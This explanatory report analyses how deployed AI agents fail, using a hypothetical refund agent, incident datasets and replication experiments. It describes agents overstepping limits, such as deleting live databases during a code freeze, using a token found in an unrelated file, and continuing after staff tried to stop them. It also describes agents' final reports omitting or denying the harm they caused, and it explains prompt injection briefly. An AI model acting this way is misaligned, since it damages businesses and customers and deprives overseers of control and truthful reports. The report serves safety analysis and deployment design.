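# How deployed AI agents fail at their integrations, handoffs and escalation paths

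## What a deployed agent is made of, and where the design can fail

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. A tool is any operation that other software offers the program, such as looking up a record, running a command or sending a payment. Companies use agents to write and run code, answer customers, move money and change live databases. Agents sometimes delete the wrong files or pay the wrong amount, often without an attacker. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents to test their causes. They found that in the real-world cases without an attacker, the agent did the task it was given but missed an ordinary danger in its surroundings.

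The harm such a slip does depends on the design around the model, especially its integrations, handoffs and escalation paths. An integration is any connection through which an agent reads from or acts on another system. A handoff is the transfer of unfinished work, and of responsibility for it, between an agent and a person, between two agents, or between two organisations. Escalation means passing a decision or a warning to someone with more authority or knowledge, and an escalation path is the route it takes.

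### One refund from start to finish

Suppose an online furniture shop runs an agent for refund requests. The agent can read the shop's orders, call the company that handles its card payments, email customers and refer a case to the support staff. One Friday evening, a customer writes that the £46 lamp in order 10482 arrived with a cracked base and asks for her money back.

Her message goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls, keeps its history and enforces limits. To fetch the email, the harness presents a credential, a secret such as a token that proves permission. A credential's scope is what it permits, which here is reading and sending mail from the support address. The harness then assembles the model's context, the text it will work from: the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt, which includes the refund policy), descriptions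 of the tools, and the customer's message. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness sends the history again each time and has to shorten it when it grows too long. Because the context is one stretch of text, the shop's instructions and a stranger's email reach the model together. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

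The model first decides to look up the order. It can only produce text, so it writes a request with the name of the lookup tool and the number 10482. The harness turns the request into a real query, using a second credential that can read orders but not change them. The query returns a record of one lamp, priced at £46 and delivered four days ago, with the identifier of the card payment. The harness adds the record to the context and calls the model again, and this loop repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the harness stops it. On the next turn, the model compares the record with the policy, which allows refunds for damage reported within 30 days, and decides that the lamp qualifies. That step needs no credential because nothing outside the harness changes.

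Then the model requests the refund, and the harness sends the call with a third credential, a key from the payment company. Connections like this often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for loading and calling tools that others publish. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The refund call can be very short. Stripe, a large payment company, explains in *Create a refund* that the caller supplies a payment's identifier and, for a partial refund, an amount. Stripe sends the money to the card that paid. It rejects the request if the payment has already been refunded in full or if the amount is more than what remains. The page lists no check that the payment is the one the customer complained about.

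An approval gate holds an action, such as a refund, until a person or a fixed rule allows it. Stripe's page *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* marks refund creation as a step for human confirmation when an agent connects through MCP. The page for the direct call mentions no such step. A shop that chooses the direct call could therefore lose human review of every refund, perhaps without noticing. The furniture shop's first version uses a direct call and has no gate.

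Finally, the model drafts a message telling the customer that her money is on its way, and the harness sends it using the mailbox credential. Sending it is an irreversible action, meaning that nobody can undo its effect afterwards. The shop can send a correction, but the customer has already read the first message.

If she had added that the lamp scorched her table, the policy would not have settled the case. The model would then call a different tool, and the harness would open a ticket in the staff queue under a fourth credential. That call escalates the case, because someone with authority must decide about the table, and it also hands over the work of answering her. Either the escalation or the handover can fail alone. A manager may decide within the hour while nobody writes to the customer, or a complete and well-written ticket may sit unread until Monday. *When AI Agents Act on Our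 Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intervention or handoff failure" for cases where people have recognised a problem but their attempt to stop the agent, or to move the matter to a person, does not restore human control. For instance, one telecommunications firm's agent kept dispatching field technicians while staff tried to stop it.

### Where the model ends and the harness begins

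Whoever set up the harness made many of the choices in that walkthrough. Under the definition in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, when validation runs and when the work may stop. A supplier can change any of this without changing the model. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), coding agents' harnesses change much faster than developers retrain models, and an update can change an agent's behaviour by altering its available tools or how it handles context. A shop's refund agent may therefore behave differently in April than it did when tested in March, even if the model is the same.

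Writers disagree about how far the harness should check the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) leaves all reasoning to the model. The harness carries out the calls and confines them, but it "does not second-guess model outputs". A harness built this way would issue a mistaken refund if the key allowed it. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) requires at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience, and it classes a system without one as a demonstration that relies on trusting the model. This stricter definition is safer for a refund agent, but a cap on the number of turns would satisfy it without preventing a refund to the wrong person. A buyer therefore still has to ask which mistakes the controls catch.

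### A misread order number

If the model transposes two digits, it may look up order 10428, another customer's £460 desk that arrived last week. The record is genuine and recent, so the model classes the request as eligible. The payment company finds that the payment is valid and that none of it has been refunded, so it sends £460 to the other customer's card. The woman with the cracked lamp gets an email about a refund she will not receive.

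The transposed digits are a model error because the model produced a wrong output from the material it was given. The design failure is that nothing limited or caught the refund that followed. The lookup tool could have returned only orders placed from the sender's own address. The harness could have compared the name on the payment with the name on the complaint, or held any refund above £100 for a member of staff. None of these safeguards depends on the model reading more carefully. A line in the system prompt telling it to double-check order numbers would be weaker because, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue, the agent weighs a prohibition in a prompt against its other instructions and can still violate it.

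A refund can also go wrong when the model reads everything correctly. Stripe's *Guardrails for money movement* describes a demonstration agent much like the shop's, which reads a refund email, compares it with a policy file and pauses for a person's approval before it pays. It finds the customer by email address and refunds the most recent payment. That works for a customer with one purchase, but if the customer bought a rug after the lamp broke, the agent would follow its method and propose to refund the rug. Whether the approver notices depends on what the approval request shows.

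The two kinds of fault are harder to separate once one asks why the model erred. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes of incidents into "cognitive errors" (visible flaws in observing, understanding, deciding or executing, which don't imply a humanlike mind), system factors such as training and the code around the model, and contextual factors such as the available tools and information. They treat cognitive errors as the most immediate cause of harm and trace them to the other two. In one of their examples, a support agent normally looks up a customer's order history before giving advice. When the order system limits how many queries it will accept, the agent sometimes cannot see the history and gives generic advice. Someone who read only the transcript would blame the model, although the fault began in the integration with the order system.

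This division is older than language models. Writing about medical accidents, the psychologist James Reason separated active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with a patient or a system. Latent conditions are weaknesses left by designers, builders and managers, and they can lie dormant for years. Reason (2000) writes in *Human error* that nearly all adverse events combine the two. The exact form of an active failure is often hard to foresee, but people can find and fix a latent condition before an adverse event occurs. Nobody at the shop can predict which digits the model will swap, but anyone can see at launch that no rule compares the two names.

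Reason was writing about nurses and plant operators, and his article gives no count to support "nearly all". In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) similarly hold that an agent's model behaviour does harm in combination with credentials, tool access, untrusted content and delegated authority. They base their catalogue on this premise but do not test it.

The experiments of Wang, Alam and colleagues come closer to a test. They built offline copies of reported incidents, each around a suspected hazard, meaning the feature of the environment that makes an ordinary action harmful. For nearly every copy, they also built a control that differed only in having the hazard removed. One pair recreates a coding agent's deletion of a company's live database. In the first copy, the project's software tests run against the live database and wipe one of its tables. In the control,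 the tests use a temporary database. The researchers ran five current models on 108 such replications. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of control runs.

The harm rate in the controls is low partly because the team designed them so that even a deliberately reckless agent could not cause the harm. The controls still show that the agent's action is not enough to cause harm by itself, since running the tests destroys data in the copy with the hazard but not in the control. The hazard did not produce the harm by itself either, since most runs with it in place ended safely. Results varied widely between replications, with all five models causing harm in 18 and none in 51. Differences between replications accounted for 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between the five models for 2%.

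The choice of model does matter. On 63 of the replications, a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of runs, while the other five ranged from 15% to 35%. Putting the relevant fact where the model can read it is not enough to prevent harm. The team had another model review 164 harmful runs by two of the five. It found that a tool's output had shown the hazard before the agent acted in 64 of those runs, and that the agent's own text didn't name the hazard in any of the 164. The shop can expect something similar with order 10428, whose record clearly shows a stranger's name.

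The consequences of a model error depend on where people are involved in the process. Wang, Zhu and colleagues coded 695 publicly reported incidents and concluded that the same model can fail differently on the same task in different settings, depending above all on how much the agent does between points of human involvement. They relied on press reports and databases, without controlled comparisons, but the shop's case supports their conclusion. The swapped digits cost £460 if the agent sends refunds itself, but only result in a wrong draft if a clerk has to send them.

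### Why a supervisor becomes less ready to step in

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants and flight decks where people monitor a machine and take over when it goes wrong, and found that this arrangement undermines the people it relies on. The designer automates what can be automated and leaves the operator to monitor the machine and handle what it cannot. The obvious remedy for an agent's failures, having staff watch it and take over when it goes wrong, gives those staff the same role.

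People retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Those who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to step in suddenly acts on minimal information. Monitoring does not provide the missing picture. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens, and adds that an operator who must keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. These problems are especially serious during a takeover, because something is usually already wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

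At the furniture shop, the clerk who once settled forty refunds a day now sees two a week, both unusual. She has not read the correspondence, and she no longer remembers which couriers dispute damage claims. But she has more time than a plant operator, because a refund ticket can wait an hour. Bainbridge accepted manual intervention where the process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. When an agent can change a database, there may be no time to intervene. One coding agent deleted a company's data and backups in roughly nine seconds.

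There is little direct evidence of this decline among people who supervise agents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found only five incidents out of 695 in which people had come to depend on a highly autonomous system, but incident records seldom describe what the supervisor was doing beforehand. The researchers still expect Bainbridge's problem to reach ordinary users, who never had an operator's training.

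Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, having them practice on a simulator. The shop could similarly send the clerk some ordinary refunds every day, including ones the agent could have settled. That costs money, and the expense is hardest to justify when the agent is doing well. But Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to act.

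## What the incident record shows and how far to trust it

Most public knowledge of how deployed agents fail comes from news stories, companies' own accounts and complaints by the people affected. In 2026, three research teams turned such reports into datasets. At Carnegie Mellon University, Wang, Zhu and colleagues sorted 695 incidents by how the interaction between people and the system broke down. Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry, which contains 487 records. At Texas A&M University, Wang, Alam and colleagues catalogued 199 incidents and rebuilt 96 of them as experiments, using a system they call ROGUE-AI. All three datasets rely on reports that can be wrong about something as basic as whether an agent was involved.

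### A deletion blamed on an agent

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the finished second season of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*, a month before its premiere on TV4. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarised the story for the news site Omni. Aftonbladet's unnamed sources said the production company had let an agent into the server, and that many hundreds of days' work could not be recovered. Omni's headline stated the agent's role as fact, but the article reported that TV4 confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and did not know of the AI claim.

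The story that an AI agent had deleted an entire season of a Swedish reality series spread within hours. Euronews put the claim as a question in its headline, *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026), while Tom's Hardware qualified it with "reportedly" in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Two days after the first reports, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gave TV4's explanation that human error and a failed backup were to blame. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) then reported that TV4 had investigated and found no AI involved. The raw footage survives, so the show needs a new edit and will air in 2027.

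TV4's finding deserves some caution because it was investigating a loss on one of its own programmes, but it is still better evidence than anonymous sources. A company that acted on the first account would have restricted its agents' access to the server and might never have checked its backups.

Wang, Alam and colleagues collected 253 records and judged that two of them, including the television case, conflicted with the records' own sources. They had AI models compare each record with the most detailed account available, such as a company's post-mortem or the victim's statement. The models confirmed 168 records as they stood and 76 after a correction, and could not confirm seven. Most corrections concerned a number, a date or the name of a model, so the outline of a report was usually right even when a detail was wrong. AI models had also compiled the records, so some of the 76 errors may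 be theirs and not the journalists'.

An agent's account of its own work is another weak source. In the team's experiments, the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of the 136 sessions that ended in harm, and the final message from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. Anyone who reconstructs an incident from the agent's final message could miss the harm.

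### Twelve ways an interaction can fail

Wang, Zhu and colleagues began with 3,754 records from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. They searched for 98 named agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" or "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they read the sources behind 950 candidates and kept the 695 in which a deployed agent's dealings with people had caused harm.

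The search missed some cases that belonged in the collection. A random sample of 280 records it had passed over contained 23 of them. At that rate, it missed about 230 among the 2,775 records it did not pick up. None of the 23 needed a new category, which is some evidence that the categories are complete, but not that the counts are accurate.

The team derived 12 failure modes from the incidents. Five occur while the agent is working: people do not know that they are dealing with an AI or what role it has, cannot tell where its information comes from, cannot see what it is doing, cannot constrain it, or find that it has gone beyond their request. Four appear once something has gone wrong, when an error spreads unnoticed, nobody has time to stop an action, an attempt to stop it fails, or nobody can repair the result. Three develop over time, as the agent's behaviour drifts, its permissions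 stretch beyond their original purpose, or people come to depend on it. One incident can show several modes. The most common were going beyond the request (261 incidents), unclear sources (224) and errors that spread unnoticed (152).

Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents. Their agreement on the failure modes ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two coders always agree. So the labels are fairly reliable, given what the press reports contain.

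The researchers also coded each agent's autonomy as low when a person took part in each of its contributions, and high when the agent led and the person only delegated, approved or watched. There were 453 low-autonomy incidents and 242 high-autonomy ones, and all 12 modes occurred in both groups. One student asked an image tool to make her portrait look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Both systems did more than they were asked, but the journalist found out only after Operator had charged his card.

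This evidence is too weak to show that lowering an agent's autonomy never removes a kind of failure. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe the overlap as a property of their taxonomy, not of agents. They derived the failure modes from a collection that was two-thirds low-autonomy incidents, so the categories had to fit those cases from the start. The collection runs from 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy incidents come from the later years, so the effect of autonomy is hard to separate from the effect of newer products.

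The team also uses "agent" broadly. Its collection includes incidents involving companion chatbots and Alexa speakers, as well as a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot. The 12 failure modes are a useful checklist for someone launching a refund agent, but the totals come from a very different mix of products.

### Why a share of records is not a failure rate

Kumar and colleagues gathered 602 candidate reports from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, then merged duplicates, leaving 487. Each record needed a working link and a supporting verbatim quotation. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the first curator's labels, so the team has no independent measure of agreement. The researchers' employer sells agent-security products, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

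The Registry separates events that harmed someone from demonstrations that harm was possible. The mix of the two varies greatly depending on how they became public.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability or threat disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
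| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve actual harm. If researchers had published another 200 harmless demonstrations, the share would have fallen to 27% even with no change in the agents. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, the share is 24%. Excluding the largest source, an independent research site, raises that to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

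Such shares can be badly misleading when used to compare levels of autonomy. In that group of 336, harm occurred in 8% of the records where a person had to approve consequential actions and in 54% of those where the agent was fully autonomous. Most of this gap comes from what people chose to publish about each kind of system, so it isn't strong evidence for approval gates. The approval group has only 25 records, and 23 of them are demonstrations or disclosures, which rarely harm anyone whatever the design. The other two were real events, and both ended in harm. The fully autonomous group has 59 records, of which 33 were real events.

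Even a perfectly balanced catalogue of incidents would not give a failure rate, because it would leave out the times agents worked correctly. If three wrong refunds by the furniture shop's agent became public, they might be three out of a hundred refunds or three out of a hundred thousand. The Registry also has little information on the design around each agent. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not show how the controls performed, and no record includes the agent's level of tool access. The Registry therefore cannot show whether a narrower credential would have prevented the harm.

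The 92 failures that involved no adversary are still valuable as cases. They show that agents have run destructive commands and published material unprompted. A test suite made only of attacks would miss such failures.

### How much of the harm involves an attacker

The catalogue by Wang, Alam and colleagues has a narrower entry rule. An incident qualified if the team could verify it, an action the agent chose had caused the harm, and reproducing it required no model training. Of the 253 records collected, 199 qualified, and only 29 of those rely on news coverage alone. The 199 comprise 72 incidents that harmed someone in ordinary use, 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, and 38 cases from vendors' evaluations and threat reports.

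Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 researchers' demonstrations but only two of the 72 incidents with harm in use. Of those 72 incidents, 62 involved no attacker. The most common harm was lost data, in 32 cases. The leading causes were acting on the wrong target (23 cases) and what the team calls unchecked authority (21), where an agent takes a high-impact step that a human process would have confirmed or limited. The shop's refund on order 10428 would count as acting on the wrong target.

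The share of incidents without an attacker, 62 of 72 or 86%, is not a reliable estimate of the share among agent failures in general. The team had a model relabel the incidents without seeing the first labels, and the two sets of labels agreed on whether an attacker was present for 66 of the 72. The larger uncertainty is which incidents get into a catalogue, and the mix in the Registry is quite different. Its records of generative agents that took the action themselves include 34 failures without an adversary that caused harm and 44 attacks in the wild.

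Differences in scope may explain part of the gap. ROGUE-AI leaves out agents run by malicious owners, counts attack campaigns separately and starts in 2025, while the Registry goes back to 2022. Both catalogues support the claim that agents do serious damage without any attacker, but they differ on how much of the total that is.

Bug trackers and research papers also differ in the failures they record. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compared 397 failures described in academic papers with 1,196 from GitHub, where developers share code and report faults. Failures of planning, reasoning and knowledge were prominent in the papers, while those on GitHub clustered in tools, external interfaces and infrastructure. Li and colleagues caution that the difference may simply reflect which failures are easier to see in each source. If a team read only one of these sources, that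 choice would probably determine whether it worked on the model or on its connections to other systems.

### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

Incident catalogues cannot separate causes that occur together, and the best-known agent accident has several. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of a business called SaaStr. The founder had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the system, and had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. Nobody had attacked the agent. Its task seemed to need a database change despite the freeze, it had credentials for the live system, and its development work shared a database with the live site.

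Wang, Alam and colleagues treat a report like this as a causal claim that an experiment can test. In their notation, the effect of a hazard H on a harm h for a given model is

τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)].

The first term is the probability of harm when the experimenter introduces the hazard, and the second is the probability when the experimenter removes it. The "do" matters because a catalogue contains only hazards that happened to be present, alongside other conditions at the time. If the reported cause is right for that model, τ is above zero.

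In the rebuilt incident, the agent works offline in a sealed container, on a small application with a broken search function. The system prompt declares a code freeze, and the project's documentation states that the preview, test and live versions share one database. An agent that repairs the search is likely to run the tests, and the test setup recreates a table in that database, which deletes 1,206 live records. The matched control has the same code freeze and differs only in giving the tests a temporary database. After each session, a program counts the surviving rows, so the result does not depend on what the agent reports.

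Current models wiped the live rows in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. This is good evidence that a routine check can cause serious data loss when the database is shared. It is weaker evidence about what happened at Replit, because the rebuild uses other models and lacks the original conversation. The freeze is in force in both versions, so the comparison also cannot show how much the agent's disregard for it contributed.

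Deletion rates averaged about half but differed widely between models. GPT-5.6-luna did not delete the rows in any of its six main sessions or in 60 repeats. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 also ran the task three times each inside their makers' coding products, Codex CLI and Claude Code. In those sessions, both asked for permission because of the freeze, and neither deleted any rows. Most of the deletions therefore seem to have come from the other two models tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

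### What happened across the other replications

In all 108 replications, each of the five models ran three times in each condition. Overall harm rates were 18% to 33% with the hazard and at most 1% without it. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, had 64 harmful sessions out of 357 with the hazard and one out of 549 without it, so its estimated τ across the set, the difference between the two rates, is about 18 percentage points.

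These percentages don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work, because every session contained a trap copied from a reported incident. The researchers chose incidents to cover different kinds of failure, without trying to match how often each kind occurs. The rates do show that models in current use still make many of the reported mistakes when the circumstances recur.

The paper's most prominent figure, that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of replications, needs careful interpretation. The five models reproduced it in 57 of the 108 replications. The team then tried the other 51 on older or weaker models and revised some of the builds, for example by allowing more turns or supplying a product detail that the report had left out. This added 39, for a total of 96. A replication counted as successful if any model produced at least one harmful session.

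The team never reproduced the remaining 12. Seven are destructive actions or cloud operations whose reports include the harmful command but little about the session before it. One is a version of the deletion that press reports attributed to Amazon's coding agent Kiro and that Amazon blamed on misconfigured access controls. In the other five, no model took the reported step. A failed replication does not clear the agent of fault, because the missing context may have caused its error. A few harmless runs also do not show that a model is safe. After 15 sessions without harm, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of harm is about 20%.

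Results from the shipped coding products look much better at first. The researchers ran Codex CLI and Claude Code, without approval prompts, on ten rebuilt incidents of destructive action. Each product caused harm in three of 30 sessions, and all of that harm came from one incident involving Apple's iCloud, which can leave an empty placeholder on a computer while the real file stays online. Each product, in all three of its sessions on that incident, copied the placeholders to a new folder and deleted the originals, so the files were lost.

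Those low rates can't be credited to the products' harnesses, because the same two models did harm in only three and four of 30 sessions in the researchers' plain harness. The ten incidents may be ones that these two models handle well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in the plain harness, caused harm in four of the ten. The sample is also small, and by the same statistical method as above, no harm in 27 sessions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%.

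### Whether the deployment or the model decides the outcome

Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute these failures mostly to how the agent is deployed. They stress how much the agent does between points of human involvement, whether one of those points comes before the consequential step, and whether anyone can undo the result. They conclude that a more capable model alone may not resolve such failures.

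The ROGUE-AI experiments support much of this. Most of the defences the team tried around the models sharply reduced harm, and so did removing the hazard. Differences between root causes accounted for 18% of the variance in harm rates, compared with 75% for replications and 2% for models.

The choice of model matters even though it accounts for only 2% of the variance in outcomes. The five models' average harm rates were 18%, 19%, 25%, 31% and 33%, so moving from the worst to the best would cut the harm by almost half. Yet those rates have a variance of only about 0.004. For a rough comparison, suppose that a quarter of all replications always ended in harm and the rest never did. The outcomes would then have a variance of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, and 0.004 is 2% of that. The share also depends on which models are in the sample. These five are current models from leading developers, and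 they resemble each other more than the 108 deliberately varied scenarios do. Adding a much weaker model would raise the figure.

How much the model matters also depends on the kind of mistake. For four of the root causes, the table gives the share of sessions with the hazard that ended in harm.

| Root cause | Replications | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.6-sol | GPT-5.6-luna | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
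|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 10 | 18% | 17% | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| Unchecked authority | 19 | 29% | 43% | 32% | 43% | 44% |
| Untrusted instruction | 43 | 0% | 9% | 7% | 28% | 22% |
| Disregard of an explicit rule | 8 | 23% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 23% |

Some models never failed and others failed in more than a fifth of sessions in each of two categories, explicit rules and untrusted instructions (which includes prompt injection). The five models failed at almost the same rate on wrong targets, though this could be partly luck because that category had only ten replications. Still, these results give a shop worried about refunding the wrong customer little reason to expect much from switching among the five.

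In 23 replications, none of the five current models repeated the failure but an older or weaker model did, which gives some support to the view that better models will remove many failures. In one of these, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, repeated a trading agent's mistaken transfer of $441,000. Wang, Alam and colleagues conclude that current models no longer make the mistakes described in these reports. However, they tested the older models only on incidents that the current ones had not repeated, so this comparison could reveal improvements but not cases where newer models do worse.

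The best evidence for this view is the 12% harm rate of Claude Sonnet 5.5, the newest model in the study. It avoided harm in five replications where at least four of the other models had repeated it, including the iCloud deletion, which both coding products had failed. The comparison covers only 63 of the 108 replications, because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies for 30 and a setup error left out 15. The 95% interval for the harm rate runs from 9% to 18%, so chance could explain the improvement over the best earlier model, which had a rate of 15%, but not the improvement over the worst.

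The two positions can be partly reconciled, because a harmful session needs both a hazard and a model that misses it. Suppose the shop's agent handles 40 refunds a day and one request in 500 contains a hazard, such as a second order with a very similar number. If the model misses a quarter of these hazards, the shop refunds the wrong person about once every 50 days, compared with about once every 104 days if the model misses 12%. If the lookup tool returns only orders placed from the sender's own address, this particular mistake stops almost entirely, whichever model the shop uses.

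However, both that comparison and the experiments overstate how much fixing the deployment helps. The researchers knew which hazard to remove because an accident had already revealed it. The shop can remove the hazards it has thought of, but it depends on the model to notice the rest. No dataset measures how many unforeseen hazards a typical deployment contains, so the incident record cannot show whether the next pound is better spent on a stronger model or on the systems around it.

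A more direct test would hold the model and the task fixed and vary how much the agent may do between human checks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues propose such a test. ROGUE-AI varies the hazard and the model, and includes some replications with extra defences, but it does not systematically vary how much the agent may do between checks.

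## Granting the agent credentials and access

Narrow credentials limit the damage even from hazards that nobody foresaw. A payment company, for example, refuses any call that the agent's key does not permit, whatever led the agent to make it. Security engineers use the term "least privilege" for giving a program only the permissions it needs for its task. Wang, Alam and colleagues recommend this for agents, and suggest keeping credentials for live systems in an account that the agent cannot use. People often grant too much access anyway, because a narrow credential may not work at the first attempt.

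### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had a coding agent working on a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system that customers do not use. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It needed a token to do that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every operation in Railway's API (the interface through which programs send Railway instructions), including deleting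 live storage.

The agent sent a single request with the token and the identifier of the volume that held the live database. Railway did not ask for confirmation or require the request to state which environment it was meant for. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. He recalled in an interview with Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he was watching from his computer and then got texts because systems were going down.

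The deletion also removed Railway's backups of the volume, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS's newest customers were still being billed, although their accounts were missing from the restored database. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

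The data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a 27 April message in which Crane passed on the news from Railway's chief executive.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented this as a confession, but agents' accounts of their own work are weak evidence, and Wang, Alam and colleagues set them aside when looking for causes. The main rule the agent said it had broken was narrower than Crane's reading suggests. It banned destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, but the agent had deleted the volume through a web request.

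### Railway's side

Railway's reply agrees with Crane about the sequence of events. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, disagrees with Crane mainly about what the token could have been and what happened to the backups.

Crane had complained that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so that every token was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access:

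- An account token reaches everything in the customer's account, across all its workspaces.
- A workspace token reaches one workspace, the area a team shares.
- A project token reaches one project, and the customer can narrow it to one environment, such as staging.
- OAuth, a standard for letting an outside application act for a user, grants only the permissions that the user has explicitly approved.

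Crane had an account token. If the list is accurate, he was wrong that tokens could not be limited to one environment. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required.

The list seems to support Crane's claim about operations. The first three levels restrict where a token works, and Abdelwahab mentions no way to restrict which operations it can perform there. A staging token would have prevented the deletion, but it could not have managed the live site's domains, which is presumably what Crane wanted the token for. A token limited to the live environment could have managed those domains but, as far as the description shows, could also have deleted the live database. Abdelwahab's statement that "the right scope existed" is therefore true for the agent's task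 but doubtful for the token's original purpose.

Railway also delayed deletions made in its dashboard, the web page that people use, but not those made through its API. A dashboard deletion waited 48 hours and the customer could undo it, while an API deletion ran immediately. Abdelwahab explains that release scripts and other automated programs had always relied on the API carrying out a request as soon as the caller proved its identity. That is reasonable for a script that a developer wrote and tested beforehand, but an agent composes its command on the spot, as a person does, and then sends it through the API built for scripts.

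At least one other customer had already run into this difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the API at about 20:40 UTC on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API deleted volumes permanently and immediately, as its documentation stated. Railway's staff therefore knew that the API lacked the dashboard's protection. The forum shows no exact date for the reply, but the employee almost certainly wrote it before Railway changed the API later that month, because it describes immediate deletion as current. The customer did not mention an agent, and a person could make the same mistake.

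The two accounts of the backups are easier to reconcile. Crane cited Railway's documentation, which says that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane could neither see nor restore those copies that weekend, so they were of no use to him then. The forum customer, who had the same kind of loss, was told only that the deletion was permanent.

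Railway has since changed the API so that every deletion waits 48 hours, and it now delays deleting the backups too. It also promised to review how customers choose a token's level. The delays make a mistaken deletion recoverable, but they do not reduce the access granted by any token already stored in a customer's files.

### Granting access in order

Granting access begins with a list of the operations the task needs, written before anyone creates a credential. Repairing a credential mismatch in staging, for example, requires reading some settings and changing one of them, but not deleting storage. The list takes perhaps an afternoon to write. The greater inconvenience comes later, when the agent needs a legitimate operation that nobody listed and has to stop until someone adds it.

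The agent then needs its own account and credentials. Railway's API handled the agent's request as it would have handled a release script's, because nothing in the token distinguished them. If the furniture shop lends its refund agent the support clerk's login, the log will show that the clerk refunded the £460 desk, and cutting off the agent will also lock her out. With a separate account, someone has to set it up, possibly pay for another licence, and remember to close it when the agent is retired.

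A useful credential limits which systems and records the agent can reach, which operations it can perform there, and how much or how often it can perform them. Many suppliers offer only some of these limits, as Railway did. If the supplier's narrowest option is still too broad, the company can keep the credential in a small service that the agent calls and that accepts only approved requests. Somebody has to build and maintain that service, and the agent stops working when the service breaks.

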